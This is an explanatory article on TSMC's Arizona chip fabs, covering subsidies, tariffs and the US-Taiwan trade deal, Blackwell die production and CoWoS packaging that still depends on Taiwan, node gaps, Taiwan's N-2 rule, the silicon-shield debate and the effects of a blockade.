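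The credit may also have influenced TSMC's schedule. As amended in 2025, the law covers only property whose construction begins by the end of 2026, and TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab on 4 December 2026. Unless Congress extends the credit to fabs that TSMC starts later, the credit will be worth far less than $93 billion, which is 35% of the whole $265 billion.

TSMC still has to provide most of the money itself. At the end of 2025, its Arizona subsidiary had assets of NT$918 billion, or about $29 billion, and 70% of its funding was equity, all owned by TSMC. TSMC's shareholders therefore bear most of the risk that demand will fall short of expectations.

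### Tariffs and the January 2026 deal

Trump preferred tariffs to grants for bringing chip production to the United States. In August 2025 he threatened a tariff of about 100% on imported chips, with an exemption for companies building factories in the country. In January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips, exempted those for American data centers, and said a broader tariff might follow.

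The same month, the United States and Taiwan announced their trade deal, which cut the general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Foreign media had reported beforehand that Taiwan won this cut in exchange for more TSMC capacity in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan. The general tariff did not apply to semiconductors, so the cut mainly benefited Taiwan's other exporters. Taiwan's government therefore had its own reasons to want TSMC to expand in Arizona.

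The most relevant terms for chipmakers cover any future tariffs on semiconductors. A Taiwanese company building a fab in the United States can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying them. Once the fab is complete, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity, which gives the company a reason to keep building. A fab designed for 20,000 wafers a month would allow duty-free imports equivalent to 50,000 wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards.

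The deal also includes $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies, in chips and other industries. The U.S. Department of Commerce described a second $250 billion as "additional Taiwan investment" in the semiconductor supply chain, but under the January terms it consists of credit guarantees from Taiwan's government. Guarantees help companies borrow, so it is misleading to call the combined $500 billion investment.

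In September 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed splitting chip production equally between Taiwan and the United States, and Taiwan rejected the idea, according to Associated Press' *Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC sees nearly 40% jump in its net profit* (2025). When the trade deal was announced, Lutnick said the aim was to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied in February 2026 that this was impossible.

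### Subsidies, tariffs or demand?

Subsidies mattered most until 2024, while TSMC was tying its plans to government support. The grant did not grow after that, so it cannot explain the $200 billion that TSMC has pledged since. The increased tax credit makes those later fabs cheaper, but Congress passed the increase four months after TSMC's March 2025 pledge.

The main evidence that tariffs influenced TSMC's pledges is their timing. TSMC made the March 2025 pledge less than two months after Trump returned to office threatening chip tariffs, and the July 2026 pledge followed the trade deal. Morningstar analysts quoted by Associated Press doubted that tariffs would hurt TSMC much, because its customers have so few alternatives. They may be right about TSMC's sales, but a tariff would still raise those customers' costs and give them a reason to ask for American wafers.

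Demand explains how much TSMC is building but not why it is building in Arizona, since it could meet the same demand from Taiwan, where it is also expanding and its costs are lower. Wei credits the July pledge to American customers, who probably do want local supply. But they want it partly because of the tariff threat and the risk of a conflict over Taiwan, so demand and politics are not fully separate causes.

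Most likely, subsidies got the project started, political pressure made it much larger, and demand for AI chips made the expansion affordable. If demand weakened, TSMC would probably slow work on the later fabs even with tariffs in place. If the tariff threat disappeared while demand stayed strong, the company would probably finish the fabs already under construction but build more of the later ones in Taiwan.

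## Which steps of AI chip production still depend on Taiwan?

The Phoenix fab can make the processor dies for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, but TSMC has no plant in the United States that can package them, so the dies have to go to Taiwan before anyone can use them. Taiwan also has all of TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm production and most of its research.

### The path of a Blackwell processor

Blackwell is a generation of Nvidia processors for AI data centers. The large ones each contain two dies, which TSMC makes on a version of its 4 nm process. In July 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that TSMC's Phoenix site had produced some of the first dies for the GB300, a module with two Blackwell processors and one general-purpose processor (CPU).

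A wafer spends about three months in the fab. Machines then test each die electrically, and the wafers go to Taiwan by air. The flight adds little to the cost because a thousand wafers weigh about 130 kg without their containers.

In Taiwan, TSMC joins the two dies to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most of which comes from South Korea. The finished processor goes through further tests, because packaging can damage a die or leave a faulty connection. Manufacturers then mount the processors on circuit boards and build them into servers. Some of this work has moved to the United States. Saleem notes that Foxconn has a plant for GB300 servers in Houston and that Wistron has set up an assembly line in Dallas.

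Production of a Blackwell server can therefore start in Arizona and end in Texas, with a trip across the Pacific and back in between. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) also reported in July that crucial packaging steps remained offshore. No company has since announced that it has packaged an Arizona-made AI die in the United States. TSMC's own Arizona packaging plant was still in early construction in December, according to GeekRadar.

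### How CoWoS works

TSMC packages most AI accelerators with a method called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". The processor dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring that connects them. Thousands of tiny solder bumps attach them to the interposer. The interposer then goes onto a substrate, a small circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart for the server's main board.

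The fine wiring connects the processor to its memory. Each HBM stack in a Blackwell processor has 1,024 data connections, so eight stacks have more than 8,000. An ordinary circuit board has no room for that many wires between the two.

An AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in this memory, and the processor has to read them repeatedly. A Blackwell processor in a GB300 can read about 8 terabytes per second, so it can read 200 gigabytes of weights in about 25 milliseconds. At 0.5 terabytes per second, which is typical of a server CPU with ordinary memory, this would take 400 milliseconds. Until the dies are packaged, they have no connection to this memory and no usable power supply, so even a flawless wafer can't be used for AI.

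Packaging is also risky, because one bad connection can ruin two expensive dies and eight memory stacks. Customers therefore have good reason to test a new packaging plant thoroughly before sending it large orders.

The packages are getting larger too. In October Wei said that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and was developing packages 9 and 14 times that area (张). Larger packages hold more dies and memory, but fewer fit on each wafer of interposers.

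When an analyst asked in July about Intel's competing packaging method, EMIB-T, Wei welcomed it as a way to ease the packaging shortage that was limiting customers' growth. More packaging elsewhere would also help TSMC sell wafers. Until packaging capacity grows, extra AI wafers from Phoenix will not lead to more finished processors.

Most of that growth is happening in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how TSMC is turning sugarcane fields in Taibao, a city of about 40,000 people, into one of the world's largest advanced packaging bases.

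### What does Phoenix make now?

Apple, AMD and Nvidia all use the Phoenix fab. Apple's 100 million chips are for products such as iPhones, iPads and watches. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December that the company had shipped millions of Arizona-made processors (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). GeekRadar reports that AMD has validated its fifth-generation EPYC server processors in Phoenix and plans to make the sixth generation there on the 2 nm process, but AMD has not given a date.

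A processor described as made in Arizona can contain dies made elsewhere. A fifth-generation EPYC combines several computing dies with a separate die that handles memory and other connections. TSMC makes this separate die on an older 6 nm process, which it does not run in Phoenix.

TSMC does not publish Phoenix's wafer output, so these estimates are rough. TSMC Arizona had revenue of about $2.1 billion in 2025, which at $20,000 a wafer would be an average of about 9,000 wafers a month. Apple's figure for 2026 is 100 million chips. If they measure 60–100 square millimeters, each wafer yields roughly 550–1,000 good chips, and Apple would need 8,000–15,000 wafers a month. With AMD and Nvidia added, the fab could well be near the 20,000 wafers a month that TSMC planned in 2020. Apple probably takes a large share, which leaves much less for AI data centers.

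TSMC Arizona brought in about 1.8% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. The 5 nm family, which includes N4, accounted for about a third of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so TSMC Arizona's share of that family is probably around 5%. Both figures are approximate because the subsidiary may sell to the rest of the group at different prices from those customers pay.

### When could packaging start in the United States?

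TSMC confirmed in April 2026 that it had begun early construction of its first packaging plant in Phoenix (Phoenix Business Journal, *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, 2026). It plans to open the plant by 2029 (Brown, *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap*, 2026). The company has not said how many processors the plant will be able to package or which customers will use it first.

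Amkor, an American company that packages and tests chips for others, may start sooner. It broke ground on a campus in Peoria, near Phoenix, in October 2025 and planned to begin production in early 2028. In June 2026 TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement to expand advanced packaging in Arizona together, according to *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026). The agreement also covers testing, according to Focus Taiwan's 2026 report on the deal.

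Amkor has announced more than 750,000 square feet of clean room for the whole campus, but floor space is a poor guide to output because a package with two large dies and eight memory stacks takes far more work than one for a phone chip.

If these plans hold, packaging of AI processors in the United States could begin in 2028, probably on a small scale at first. By then Nvidia's main products will need newer dies. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, uses a 3 nm process, so the United States can't both make and package its dies until the second Phoenix fab is running. Saleem expects TSMC's planned plants to handle the entire workflow for Blackwell and Rubin in the United States. They would cover TSMC's own steps, but the memory would still come mainly from South Korea and many of the substrates from Japan and Taiwan.

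### How far behind is Arizona's technology?

| Node | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| N4 | 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 2–3 years |
| N3 | Fourth quarter of 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | Nearly 5 years |
| N2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | By the end of the decade (planned) | Up to about 5 years |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | No date | Unknown |

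The gap is wider for N3 than for N4, partly because TSMC delayed the second fab. It could narrow again with N2. Saleem wrote that TSMC plans to bring N2 and A16 to the United States by 2028, but the company's official target is still the end of the decade.

TSMC can still make valuable AI chips, such as Blackwell, on an older node. But its Phoenix fabs cannot yet make 3 nm or 2 nm chips, which accounted for 41% of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

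TSMC keeps adding capacity in Taiwan. It is increasing N2 production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung and expects annual capacity for the N2 family to more than double in 2027, according to 张's transcript. It has also started foundation work in Taichung on an A14 fab reported to cost $48.5 billion (TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab*). Alongside its 13 new leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan, it plans only five or six overseas.

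According to the City of Phoenix's website, TSMC expects around 30% of its capacity for 2 nm and newer chips to be in Arizona once it completes the fabs it has announced. Arizona has none of that capacity now, and construction under even the six-fab plan of 2025 was scheduled to run beyond 2030. Wei gave the same 30% figure in April 2025, before the latest $100 billion pledge, so either TSMC's plans for Taiwan have grown about as fast as those for Arizona, or the company has not updated its forecast.

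### The N-2 rule

Taiwan's government also wants TSMC to keep its newest technology in Taiwan. Under the government's N-2 policy, TSMC's overseas fabs should be at least two generations behind its most advanced ones in Taiwan. The previous policy, N-1, required a gap of one generation.

The two-generation gap, known as the N-2 standard, is a policy that officials could relax without a new law. The government's legal power comes from the Statute for Industrial Innovation, which Taiwan's legislature amended in April 2025. Under the statute, companies need approval for large overseas investments, and the government can refuse it or set conditions to protect national security.

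The policy's limit in 2028 would depend on how officials count generations. They could treat A16 as a generation of its own or, because it has the same basic type of transistor as N2, as part of the N2 generation. They could also count from the newest node in production or from one still in development.

| Way of counting | Newest node allowed in Arizona after A14 starts production in 2028 |
|---|---|
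| From A14, with A16 as part of the N2 generation | N3 |
| From A14, with A16 as a separate generation | N2 |
| From the generation in development after A14, with A16 as part of the N2 generation | A16 |

The strictest way of counting generations would conflict with TSMC's plans. N2 and A16 could not go to Phoenix until the generation after A14 entered production in Taiwan, and TSMC has not announced a date for that. A13 and A12, both due in 2029, would not count as that generation because they are extensions of A14. The conflict would begin earlier at the second fab, which is due to start making N3 chips in 2027, when N3 will be only one generation behind N2 if A16 does not count separately.

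The rule has probably made little difference so far, because TSMC already has commercial reasons to introduce new nodes in Taiwan, where its research engineers can work directly with the first production lines. The rule would matter more if American customers or officials pressed TSMC to introduce a node in Arizona and Taiwan at the same time.

### Do the fabs protect Taiwan?

Many Taiwanese see TSMC's fabs as a "silicon shield", a phrase the journalist Craig Addison popularized in the early 2000s. The idea is that other countries will help defend Taiwan because they need its chips, and China will hesitate to attack because it needs them too. If so, every fab TSMC builds abroad could make Taiwan a little less safe. For this reason, opposition politicians have accused the government of giving away the country's most important asset.

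Taiwan's chip industry now does less to deter China from attacking, for reasons unrelated to Arizona. American export controls already stop TSMC from making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so China would lose less from a shutdown in Taiwan than it once would have. It might even see a shutdown as an advantage, since the United States would lose much more. China would still suffer badly from the war itself and from losing Taiwan's other chips. But its claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, and a government prepared to fight over the island might accept those losses.

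How moving chip production would affect American support for Taiwan is also uncertain. The United States had strategic reasons to support Taiwan before TSMC existed, including the island's position between Japan and the Philippines. US Commerce Secretary Lutnick has argued that America could better protect Taiwan if it made more chips at home. A president who did not fear an immediate chip shortage might find it easier to resist Chinese pressure, but might also care less about what happened to Taiwan.

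Taiwan's "silicon shield", its importance to chip production, probably gives it some protection, though nobody can measure how much. TSMC's Phoenix plants have hardly reduced America's need for Taiwan so far. The debate over whether they will weaken the shield is mainly about the 2030s, when Arizona could have both newer process nodes and its own chip packaging.

### What if shipments from Taiwan stopped today?

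If a blockade stopped all chips, parts and people from leaving Taiwan, existing AI data centers would keep running but would soon struggle to get new processors. TSMC held 82 days of inventory at the end of September 2026, but much of it was probably unfinished wafers in Taiwan, which a blockade would keep from reaching customers.

The Phoenix fab could continue making N4 wafers for a while. If it made only Blackwell dies, at 20,000 wafers a month and 50 good dies per wafer, it would produce a million dies a month, enough for 500,000 processors. Phoenix's actual AI output would be much lower unless TSMC took capacity away from Apple and AMD. Without packaging, none of the dies could be made into finished Blackwell processors.

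The quickest solution would probably be to package the dies elsewhere. Amkor has advanced packaging plants in South Korea, and Intel has one in New Mexico. Neither could take over TSMC's work right away, because engineers would need many months at least to adapt the package to different equipment, find interposers and substrates, and test the result. Packaging the dies would also require HBM from South Korea, where a war over Taiwan could disrupt shipping.

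AMD's server processors use simpler packaging, which AMD can do outside Taiwan, but they also need the 6 nm connection die, which Phoenix does not make. Without it, AMD could not complete more processors even if it had plenty of computing dies.

Phoenix would also lose support that it normally gets from Taiwan:

- **Masks:** These are the patterned plates that project a design onto the wafer. Phoenix has the masks for its current products, but TSMC makes its most advanced masks mainly in Taiwan, so new designs and replacements would be difficult.
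- **Engineers:** Many experienced staff in Phoenix came from Taiwan and could stay, but they could no longer call in specialists from the home fabs.
- **Materials and parts:** Japan, Europe and the United States supply many of the chemicals, wafers and machines. Some chemicals and spare parts come from Taiwanese companies, and a fab can stop for lack of a single one.
- **Research:** TSMC develops its new nodes in Taiwan and has not yet opened its planned research center in Arizona. Phoenix could keep using N4, but the start of N3 would probably slip and work on later nodes could stall.

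Estimates of the economic damage cover much more than AI. In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated that losing Taiwan's foundries for a year would cost electronics makers about $490 billion in revenue. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of annual output, and a blockade about 5%, including financial shocks and lost trade in other goods. The 2021 estimate predates the AI boom, so the same interruption would probably cost chip buyers more today.

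The 2021 study also estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion. That now looks optimistic for AI chips. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, even though Taiwan's engineers and suppliers were available throughout.
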